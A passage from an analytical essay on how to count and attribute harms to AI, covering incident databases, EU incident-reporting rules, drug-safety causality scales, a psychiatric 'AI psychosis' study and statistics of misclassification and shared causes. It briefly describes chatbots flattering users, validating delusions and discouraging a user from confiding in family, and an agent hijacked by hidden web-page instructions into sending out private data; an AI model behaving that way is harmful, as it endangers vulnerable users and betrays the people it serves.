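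An analyst can treat AI as a cause, which sorts the events being counted, or as an exposure, which sorts the people in the denominator. In the first method, investigators label each loss or crash by its cause, and the analyst computes a rate for each label. In the second, the analyst divides people into chatbot users and non-users, counts every suicide in both groups and computes the rate ratio. Nobody has to decide which suicides the chatbot caused, but the analyst needs to know who used one. This information has to cover the living as well as the dead, including those whose deaths no reporter connected with a chatbot.

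Even when records include AI as a cause category, a label such as "AI-enabled" records only how a criminal carried out a fraud. The customer might still have lost the money without AI.

Rules for judging single cases can also give an inaccurate total when AI is an exposure. In the earlier example of one million chatbot users, 110 died by suicide, compared with an expected 100. If nothing else distinguishes these deaths, and the chatbot prevented none, the chance that it caused any particular one is 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. An investigator who attributed a death to the chatbot only when it was more likely than not to have made the difference would attribute none of the 110, and so miss the ten it caused. If the rate ratio were 3, there would be 300 deaths, and the same investigator would attribute all of them to the chatbot, including the 100 that would have happened anyway. The investigator's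 answer changes from no to yes once the rate ratio exceeds 2. Evidence about an individual, such as a chat log, can raise or lower the chance in that case, so it matters what evidence each rule requires investigators to look for.

### Rules for a single event

Atherton and McGregor explain that, under the AIID's but-for test, the AI system must have played an important role in the specific harm but need not have been its sole or dominant cause. The system might have given a wrong answer, failed to detect something, made a harmful recommendation, or been used as a criminal's tool. An AI company's involvement is not enough, and neither is the fact that an organisation calls its program "AI". The editors apply the test to what public sources allege, so an incident can pass without proof that the system was defective.

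The European Union's AI Act also uses the OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly", which sets no limit on how indirect the link may be. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an online copy of the law, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such an incident once they establish a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and sets a general deadline of 15 days.

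The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version. Under the draft, an AI malfunction counts as a cause when a properly working system would have avoided the harm "in its concrete form", or would more probably than not have avoided it. This is a but-for test much like the AIID's. The guidance also accepts indirect causation, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* cites its examples of a misread medical scan and a biased recruitment tool. In both, a person may act on the system's output before anyone comes to harm. The threshold is uncertain because the law's "reasonable likelihood" could be a lower standard than the draft's "more probable".

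The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said the reporting rules would apply from August 2026. An amendment has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents was also postponed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and has the office receive serious-incident reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required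 a report of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but may not require one for future incidents. Official reports are therefore unlikely to provide a complete count of incidents soon.

Death certificates follow a different rule. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. For a suicide, that means intentional self-harm by a particular method. A conversation with a chatbot, a divorce, or the loss of a job does not become the underlying cause, even if the person would have lived without it. Not tracing the chain back any further gives the WHO statistics that countries can compare, but it also means the statistics cannot show how many suicides followed chatbot use.

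Drug safety specialists face the problem most similar to judging whether a chatbot caused harm, since patients who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. They grade their confidence that the drug caused each event. The WHO-UMC scale, from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two more grades for reports that lack the necessary information. An assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the event, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the problem came back when the patient took it again. The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, consists of ten scored questions based on similar considerations.

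### One death under two rules

Suppose the man who talked to a chatbot every night for months had suffered from depression for years. His chat logs show that his messages became more hopeless as he spent more hours with the chatbot, and that it once advised him not to confide in his sister. A coroner has confirmed that he died by suicide.

An AIID editor would probably accept this case once a newspaper or a lawsuit had described it. If the chatbot had not discouraged him, he might have told his sister, and the harm would arguably not have happened in the same way. But the case could pass the test even if he would otherwise have died a month later or by another method, because the specific harm would have been different. The same is true under the EU's draft, because of the phrase "in its concrete form". A list of events that pass such a test can therefore include more deaths than AI added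 to the total.

The Naranjo scale was not designed for conversations, but most of its questions carry over if "drug" becomes "chatbot":

| Question | Points for yes / no | This case |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Allegations only: 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes: +2 |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | Unknown: 0 |
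| Did the problem return on renewed exposure? | +2 / −1 | Unknown: 0 |
| Could other causes have produced it alone? | −1 / +2 | Depression: −1 |
| Did it also occur with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Unknown: 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | Does not apply: 0 |
| Was it worse at higher doses? | +1 / 0 | More hours, more despair: +1 |
| Had the person reacted similarly before? | +1 / 0 | Unknown: 0 |
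| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Coroner's finding: +1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

A total of 1 to 4 means "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite". The case would also rate "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale, because his illness could explain the death. Evidence that would get the case into the AIID would therefore rate only "possible" in drug safety, where the assessor has to consider other causes explicitly.

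Two of the answers are debatable. He may have spent more time with the chatbot because he was getting worse, in which case the point for dose should be removed and the total falls to 2. If he had no history of depression, an assessor might answer that there was no other possible cause. That would add three points and make the case "probable", although people with no known mental illness also die by suicide.

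When someone has died, nobody can learn what would have happened if they had stopped using the chatbot or started again. Cases of psychosis, or loss of touch with reality, can provide better evidence. The scale adds three points if a patient's delusions fade when he stops using the chatbot and return when he resumes. Even then, he may have stopped when he entered hospital, where he also received medication and slept properly for the first time in weeks, and either could explain the improvement.

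The AIID has experimented with recording degrees of confidence. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) accept that uncertainty is unavoidable in records built from incomplete public reports. One of the classification schemes they discuss separates what is known about a technical failure from what is only likely or possible. In 2024 it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. The scheme concerns why a system failed, so editors would not use it to record how confident they are that the man would have lived without the chatbot.

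### Psychosis in the Vanderbilt records

Psychiatrists and psychologists have begun to make such judgements from medical records. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on patients in behavioural health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for words related to AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read the remaining notes, discarded incidental matches and sorted 73 patients into three groups. Seventeen had used AI in a neutral way, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. The raters judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in the other 28, which the researchers call "AI psychosis".

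The team then classified those 28 patients by the part the chatbot had played:

| Type | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
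| None of these | | 1 |

Only the three catalyst cases fit the description of a psychosis that would not have begun without AI. An amplifier makes an illness worse, so the episode might have happened anyway in a milder form. Deciding how much each cause contributed to such an event is a further problem. In the object cases, the person might have had a delusion about something else, as people had delusions about radio and television before chatbots existed. Putting all 28 cases into one cause category would hide these differences. In addition, 25 of the 28 people had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

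The raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of decisions about the three groups and 83.3 per cent of decisions about the types, and a third researcher settled the rest. Two people assigning types at random in the final proportions would agree about 47 per cent of the time, mainly because amplifier is so common. Neither reported percentage matches a whole number of patients out of 73 or 28, so the researchers may have calculated agreement over encounters instead. Agreement measures only consistency, since two raters who read the same clinician's note can both accept a mistake in it. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

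The study's main result is a prevalence of 0.013 per cent, but the paper describes the denominator in two ways. In the results, the researchers give the figure as a share of patients receiving mental health care, which matches 28 divided by 215,712 patients. In the discussion, they describe the same figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, which would require a smaller denominator. If one in twenty of the 215,712 patients had such a diagnosis, for example, the prevalence among them would be about 0.26 per cent.

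Bergson and colleagues also say that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but the similarity is little evidence that either is right, because they measure different things. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever their cause, in 0.07 per cent of its weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages. The Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose symptoms chatbots had reportedly worsened.

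Seventeen of the 28 AI psychosis patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions involving AI alone. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask more questions, and record more of the answers, when a patient arrives with psychosis for the first time. The notes probably miss most chatbot use, since they document it for only 45 patients with psychosis, in years when chatbots were becoming an everyday product. If clinicians mention a chatbot mainly when they suspect it caused harm, the records will make harmful use look more typical than it is.

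The timing of the interactions is similarly ambiguous evidence of causation. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with users. That period makes up about 57 per cent of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 interactions in it. The model may have contributed to the increase, but so may growth in chatbot use and greater awareness among clinicians. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

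They also cite a similar Danish study. In November 2025, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard released early data from a large psychiatric service on the "potentially harmful consequences" of chatbot use among patients with mental illness. The word "potentially" makes this description more careful than "AI psychosis", which implies that AI caused the illness. Both studies start with people already in psychiatric care, so they can show how chatbots appear in an illness, but measuring whether users become ill more often also requires data on people who never became patients.

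### Labels without evidence of cause

Software that labels incidents automatically can make a causal inference that the Vanderbilt researchers avoided. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* includes a language model's explanations of why each of ten articles from November 2025 describes an incident. One article is about OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week. The model's output for that article was that the data showed "a direct or indirect causal link" between using ChatGPT and harm to health. But the estimate includes no comparable figure for non-users.

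Elsewhere in the entry, the model treated an allegation as fact. Its output described lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, then classified the harm as direct and realised. Two of the ten articles are the same fact-checking report from different local television stations, so they are not independent sources. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. Some of the lawsuits may be well founded, so the entry may still describe real harm, but the model's classification adds no evidence for their claims.

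Another tracker, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), describes an event whose cause is unknown. In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from.

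The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among the 48 incidents in its *LLM Production Incident Tracker*. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. According to Newsroom America, the tracker's published method excludes rulings that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Its screening combines a text-matching rule with a model that must supply an exact quotation from the document. This check can confirm that a court discussed AI, but the quoted passage may be a denial. It is not known whether the mistake came from the model, the rule or a human editor.

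AI could still have produced the citations, perhaps through a tool that the lawyer did not recognise as AI. Language models are known to invent cases, and her denial does not prove that AI was not involved. But a reader of the tracker cannot distinguish this case from one with much stronger evidence. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1576*, a federal judge in Kansas found that lawyers had filed AI-generated citations without checking them, and fined five of them a combined $12,000. The evidence in the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan* falls between the two, since the opposing party asserted that AI had produced the false citations in a divorce appeal. A database that graded its attributions, as drug-safety specialists do, could keep all three cases and let readers choose how much evidence to require.

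### What wrong labels do to a count

Statisticians describe labelling errors, or misclassification, with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true AI cases that receive the AI label. Specificity is the share of other cases that correctly do not. Together they determine the count:

labelled cases = sensitivity × true AI cases + (1 − specificity) × other cases

Suppose that investigators sort 1,000 losses with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The result depends heavily on how common the true cases are:

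| | 200 true AI cases | 10 true AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases with the AI label | 160 | 8 |
| Other cases with the AI label | 16 | about 20 |
| Total with the AI label | 176 | about 28 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 9% | 71% |

With 200 true cases, the count is 12 per cent too low, because the 40 missed cases outnumber the 16 false ones. With 10 true cases, it is nearly three times the true number, and most of the cases attributed to AI are false attributions. The investigators are equally careful in both situations, but in the second they have 990 chances to make a false attribution and only 10 to miss a true one. The rarer a kind of AI harm is, the more its count depends on specificity.

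If an analyst knows both error rates, the formula can be turned around:

true AI cases = (labelled cases − (1 − specificity) × all cases) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The bank labelled 200 of its 1,000 losses AI-enabled. With the error rates above, the true number would be (200 − 20) ÷ 0.78, or about 231. The same correction gives 51 for the first half-year and 179 for the second, so AI-enabled losses would have risen 3.5-fold instead of threefold.

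That calculation assumes the investigators worked the same way all year. If the bank trained them in June to recognise cloned voices, sensitivity will have changed. Suppose there were really 200 AI-enabled losses in each half-year and specificity stayed at 98 per cent. A rise in sensitivity from 22 to 72 per cent would then produce the bank's 50 and 150 labels, and the training alone would explain the apparent tripling.

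The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity when true cases are rare. If specificity were 97.2 per cent instead of 98, investigators would label 28 of 1,000 losses as AI-caused even if none involved AI. The bank would therefore have to measure specificity precisely. It could have its investigators label losses whose method had already been established by recordings or confessions. If they made no false attributions in 150 losses known not to involve AI, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that specificity was at least 98 per cent.

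Researchers cannot test the accuracy of the label "caused by a chatbot", because no one knows the correct answer for any suicide. But they can check whether someone used a chatbot, for instance against account records. This is another advantage of treating AI as an exposure, although errors in recording exposure also distort the result.

Errors in recording who used a chatbot usually make an effect look smaller if they are equally common among the living and the dead. In the earlier example, there were 110 suicides among a million chatbot users. If there were 100 among a million comparable non-users, the rate ratio would be 1.1. A survey that correctly recorded 80 per cent of users but wrongly recorded 2 per cent of non-users as users would show 820,000 users with 90 suicides and 1,180,000 non-users with 120, which lowers the ratio to 1.08.

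Errors in recording chatbot use can create an apparent effect where none exists if they depend on the outcome. Suppose that the chatbot makes no difference and that 100 users and 100 non-users die by suicide. Relatives and police search the phones of the dead and identify every user, while the survey of the living still misses one in five. The recorded users now have 102 suicides among 820,000 people, and the recorded non-users have 98 among 1,180,000. The rate ratio is 1.5 instead of 1 only because the search for chatbot use was more thorough among the dead.

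## Handling events that have several causes

Even with perfect labels, the bank would not know how much of its fraud is due to AI, because one loss can have several causes. For example, a criminal who clones the voice of a customer's daughter also has to know that the customer has a daughter and which number to call, and may get both from a company's leaked customer records. If the bank files the loss under only one cause, either AI or the leak, its statistics will omit the other.

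Suppose the bank has complete information about each of its 1,000 losses. Of the 200 AI-enabled losses, 120 also needed a leaked record. Of the other 800, 230 needed a leaked record but no AI. A loss "needed" something if the customer would have kept the money without it, so the example assumes for now that the criminals had no fallback method.

| | Leak needed | No leak needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
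| AI needed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| AI not needed | 230 | 570 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Removing AI would prevent 200 losses and removing leaks would prevent 350. Removing both would prevent 430, not 550, because 120 losses belong to both totals. If each loss can have only one label, the bank needs a rule for those 120:

| Rule for the 120 shared losses | AI | Leaks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
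| Label by AI first | 200 | 230 | 570 |
| Label by leaks first | 80 | 350 | 570 |
| Half to each | 140 | 290 | 570 |

AI's share of the losses is 20, 8 or 14 per cent, depending on the rule. Every row adds up to 1,000, so no row can contain both 200 and 350, the effects of removing each cause.

Splitting the shared losses in half attributes 140 losses to AI fraud. This is the average of the 200 losses the bank would prevent if it stopped AI fraud first and the 80 more it would prevent if it had already stopped the leaks. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and it might be a fair way to divide a bill between two security teams. But a manager deciding whether to buy software that detects cloned voices needs the figure of 200 if the leaks will continue, or 80 if they will stop.

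### Sufficient causes and their components

Early definitions of cause in epidemiology dealt with one factor at a time, according to *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a model in which causes act in combination. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. "Minimal" means that the set would not be sufficient without every one of its parts, which are called component causes. For example, flipping a switch lights a lamp only if the power is on, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People call flipping the switch the cause because it happens last and the other conditions are usually already in place. For the same reason, a cloned voice may stand out as the cause of a fraud that also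 depended on a data leak years earlier.

Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie with its components as slices. Several different pies can produce the same outcome, and one component can appear in several pies. All the bank's pies also have slices that the table above leaves out, such as a customer who answers the phone. If a one-day hold on large payments would have stopped 900 of the 1,000 losses, the lack of a hold accounts for 90 per cent of the losses, in addition to the 35 per cent for leaks and the 20 per cent for AI. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum of such percentages has no upper limit.

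They illustrate the overlap with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are entirely causal, people who smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 without smoking, so 75 per cent of their cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol their rate would be 4, so 67 per cent are attributable to alcohol. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases are counted twice. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur without either habit, smoking alone adds 3 and alcohol alone adds 2. The other 6 require both habits, provided that neither habit ever prevents the disease and that no case has two complete causes. These 6 are included in both the 9 cases attributed to smoking and the 8 attributed to alcohol.

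Because of this overlap, large shares for some causes don't rule out a large share for another. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assigns each case a single cause. Similarly, AI can account for 20 per cent of the bank's losses even though leaks account for 35 per cent and hasty customers for 60 per cent.

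The effect of a component also depends on how common the components it acts with are. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow legs only when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds only yellow corn to many strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, because only one strain shows it. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn will conclude that the trait comes from the diet. The trait can't be divided into a genetic part and a dietary part, because it develops only when both causes are present.

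This could also explain why the bank's AI-enabled losses rose from 50 in the first half-year to 150 in the second. Suppose that in June criminals obtained a file listing customers' relatives, which is of little use without a voice to imitate. If 10 of the 120 shared losses came before the leak and 110 after, AI-enabled losses that needed no leak stayed at 40 in each half-year. The leak would then account for the whole rise, even if voice-cloning software had neither improved nor spread.

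### When either cause would have been enough

So far, each of the 120 shared losses needed both causes. But a caller might have had a cloned voice and a leaked record when either would have convinced the customer. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined. The bank's files would look the same, with a cloned voice and a leaked record in all 120 cases, but removing one cause would have a very different effect:

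| Losses prevented by removing | If the 120 needed both causes | If either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 80 |
| Leaks alone | 350 | 230 |
| Both | 430 | 430 |
| Sum of the two separate figures | 550 | 310 |

When a loss requires both causes, the effects of removing each one separately add up to more than the effect of removing both, and when either cause is enough, they add up to less. In the second case the loss is overdetermined, so neither AI nor the leak passes the but-for test, although together they caused the loss.

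To find out which column applies, the bank would have to study attempted frauds as well as successful ones. If calls with only a cloned voice or only a leaked record rarely succeeded, but calls with both often did, the fraud probably needed both. If each worked about as well alone as in combination, one was probably enough. Banks learn of some failed attempts from customers who hung up, but few of these would make the news and reach the AI Incident Database.

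### Dividing a death among its causes

Statisticians face the same problem when a doctor lists several diseases on a death certificate. Part I describes the chain of events that led to death, and part II lists other conditions that contributed. Official statistics usually count only the underlying cause. A simple alternative is to count a death once for every disease listed in either part.

At the bank, counting every mention gives AI 200 losses and leaks 350. If the shared losses needed both causes, these are also the numbers of losses that removing each cause would prevent. But this method turns 430 losses into 550 mentions, and an analyst who treats the mentions as separate events will overstate how precise the results are. The Swedish study *Educational inequalities in all-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with gout* cites simulations in which this made confidence intervals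 too narrow.

A mention on a death certificate can also be weak evidence that a condition contributed to the death. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* that high blood pressure was the underlying cause of 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people a year but appeared on certificates at a rate of 76.4 per 100,000. Doctors often note it in old people, but the note does not establish that the patient would have lived longer without high blood pressure.

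Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, divide each death among its causes with weights that add up to 1. They tried three sets of weights and illustrated them with the certificate of a patient whose underlying cause of death was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease:

| Cause | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Equal weights | Half to underlying, rest to all others | Half to underlying, rest to part II |
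|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD (part I) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Respiratory failure (part I) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Pneumonia (part I) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Diabetes (part II) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia (part II) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Piffaretti and colleagues prefer the last column because respiratory failure and pneumonia were consequences of the lung disease, so weighting them would count one disease process several times. Diabetes and dementia, however, were separate processes.

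They applied the weights to all 552,571 deaths in France in 2010, whose certificates listed an average of 3.4 causes. With the preferred weights, the death rate was 42 per cent higher than under the official method for skin diseases, 34 per cent higher for mental disorders, and 33 per cent higher for endocrine and nutritional diseases, which include diabetes. The rate for cancer was 7 per cent lower. With equal weights, however, the rate for mental disorders was only 2 per cent higher than under the official method, and the rate for cancer was 36 per cent lower. The method can draw attention to diseases that doctors seldom choose as the underlying cause, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the weights.

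Dividing deaths among several causes can produce odd results, as it does for suicide. Bishop and colleagues gave half of each death to the underlying cause when the certificate listed contributing causes in part II, and the whole death when it listed none. In the Australian figures for 2015 to 2017, this weighting reduced suicide from 9,132 deaths to 5,850 and moved it from ninth to nineteenth among causes of death. The drop implies that about seven in ten of these certificates listed a contributing cause. If coroners began to note depression where they had previously listed no contributing cause, the weighted number would fall further, even if just as many people died by suicide. Australian coroners did record more causes over time, from an average of 2.7 per death they certified in 2006 to 3.8 in 2017.

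Chatbots would be hard to fit into such a scheme. Piffaretti and colleagues removed codes for risk factors and psychosocial circumstances before assigning weights, and they would probably have removed a doctor's note about chatbot use too.

### Choosing the weights

In *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data*, Dobson, McElwee and colleagues (2023) object that giving half of a death to the underlying cause is arbitrary. Among Australians who died at 60 or older, hypertensive disease accounts for 1.1 per cent of deaths if only the underlying cause counts, but 4.6 per cent if the underlying cause gets half. Dobson and colleagues instead give a contributing cause more weight the more often it accompanies the underlying cause across the whole dataset, which puts hypertensive disease at about 2 per cent.

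At the bank, leaks accompany 120 of the 200 AI-enabled losses. If the bank treats AI as the underlying cause, it therefore assigns 0.6 of each shared loss to the leak, and the totals are 128 for AI and 302 for leaks. If it treats the leak as the underlying cause, AI accompanies 120 of the 350 losses involving leaks and is assigned about 0.34 of each shared loss, so the totals are about 121 and 309. The bank still has to choose the underlying cause, although it no longer has to choose a weight.

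The more serious problem is that two things can occur together without one contributing much to the other's effect. If investigators listed "owned a mobile phone" as the only contributing cause of every AI-enabled loss, the phone would accompany AI 100 per cent of the time, so it would receive all the weight and AI none. In Dobson and colleagues' example of ten invented deaths, the weight for one death moves entirely from the underlying cause to a contributing one.

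Analysts can also build weights into a competing-risks model by treating each combination of causes as a separate end state. A bank customer's first loss could then involve AI but no leak (weight 1), both AI and a leak (weight ½), or no AI (weight 0). The bank computes a rate for each state as before, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. The weighted cumulative incidence of AI-enabled fraud is 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent when losses involving both AI and a leak are counted in full. The Swedish gout study used such a model to compare death rates between people with more and less education, and repeated the analysis with three sets of weights.

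Comparing groups in this way requires a further assumption about the mixed states. In one version of the model, the rate of an event with equal weights is the average of the rates of the two unmixed kinds. The bank had 80 losses from AI without a leak and 800 without AI, so this version would predict 440 losses from AI with a leak, but the bank had 120. It could still use the weighted totals, but it couldn't use this version to estimate how age, for example, affects each cause.

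With weights, each loss is counted once and the totals add up, which helps anyone who has to divide a budget or publish a table. The weights do not measure how much of the harm each cause is responsible for. If a loss needed both AI and a leak, removing either one would have prevented the whole loss, and no experiment could show that AI caused half of it.

The totals can also add up without dividing any event. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns percentages to classes of causal pies, so that people whose disease required two exposures form a separate class. Using this method, the bank would report 8 per cent of losses from AI without a leak, 12 per cent from both together, 23 per cent from leaks without AI and 57 per cent from neither. A reader can recover the 200, the 350 and the 430 from these percentages, but cannot recover all three from the weighted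 140 and 290. However, the number of classes grows quickly, from four with two causes to 1,024 with ten.

### One failure for each AI incident

Researchers have also given AI incidents single labels. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They assigned each incident one primary failure, choosing the one closest to the harm when reports described several. The counts add up to 1,331 because they leave out contributing failures.

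Jiao and colleagues include a case in which an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They coded this as a reliability failure and mentioned a contributing failure, that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. Both failures were probably necessary for the harm, since a person who looked at the image might well have recognised the crisps. The missing check also came after the detector's error, so it was arguably closer to the harm. A second coder could have applied the same rule and blamed the school's procedures instead.

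The choice affects the study's main finding, that harm to children occurs more often alongside failures of deployment, governance and use than alongside defects in models. A rule that favours the failure closest to the harm will tend to select what people did with a system over how a company trained it. Jiao and colleagues' coders had an agreement score of 0.67 on the type of failure, where 1 is perfect and researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional and do not claim that the coded failures caused the harm.

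In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose recording a chain of causes. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page was malicious, and the developer had not properly filtered the agent's inputs. If both causes are recorded, the developer and the people who deploy the agent can see what each could fix.

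Causes can also combine within a single system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes to training had looked beneficial individually but might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need internal records to discover such a combination, and Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack this information.

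### From a rate to a single case

Courts often have to decide whether AI caused one particular harm. An epidemiologist would start from the rate ratio, RR = R₁ ÷ R₀, where R₁ is the rate among the exposed and R₀ the rate among the unexposed. If the difference between the rates is causal, the excess makes up this share of the exposed cases:

excess fraction = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = 1 − 1 ÷ RR = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

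Suppose that in a year 15 of every 100,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide, compared with 10 of every 100,000 similar people who do not use it. The rate ratio is 1.5 and the excess fraction is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. This fraction can differ from the probability that the chatbot contributed to any given user's death. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes equating the two as one of the most common errors made by expert witnesses and consultants, and says that the error has entered legal precedents and legislation.

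Sander Greenland and James Robins explained the problem in 1988, and *Causal models in epidemiology* summarises their argument. The excess fraction covers only people who would have escaped the harm during the study without the exposure, and leaves out those who would have suffered it later in the study anyway. If a chatbot contributes to a man's death in March and he would otherwise have died in October, the year's total includes his death either way, so a comparison of yearly rates doesn't count it as excess. Greenland and Robins use the term "etiologic fraction" for the share of exposed cases in which the exposure played a part.

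Of the 15 deaths among users, 5 would not have happened that year without the chatbot. The rates contain no information about whether the other 10 would have happened later in the year:

| Deaths that the chatbot brought forward within the year | Deaths in which it played a part | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| 4 | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| 10 | 15 of 15 | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with rates of 15 and 10, so the etiologic fraction can be anywhere from one third to one. If the chatbot also saved some users, it must have contributed to more than five deaths to leave the same difference. The excess fraction is therefore a minimum. The 9 per cent chance in the earlier example, with 110 deaths where 100 were expected, is also a minimum because it assumes that the chatbot hastened none of the other 100.

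*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* expresses the difference as two ratios with the same numerator. The usual ratio divides the 15 deaths by everyone who would have died during the year without the exposure. The etiologic ratio divides them only by those who would have died at the same moment without it. In the middle row of the table, the usual ratio is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5, and the etiologic ratio is 15 ÷ 6, or 2.5.

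*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two exposed people, A and B, and an unexposed twin for each, who represents what would have happened without the exposure. A dies during the study, A's twin dies later in the study, and B and B's twin survive. Each group has one death, so the risks are equal and the excess fraction is zero, although the exposure contributed to the only death among the exposed. Death rates per person-year capture part of the effect. If the study lasts three years and A dies after one year and A's twin after two, the exposed group has one death in four person-years and the unexposed group has one in five. The rate ratio is 1.25, which gives an excess fraction of 20 per cent instead of the correct 100 per cent.

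Better statistics on the same two groups would not remove this uncertainty. *Causal models in epidemiology* uses the example of workers exposed to an allergen, and concludes that without strong biological assumptions, nobody can say how many of those with asthma would have developed it later without the exposure. A similar estimate for chatbots would need assumptions about how suicidal crises develop and whether someone who survives one would soon have another.

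### More likely than not

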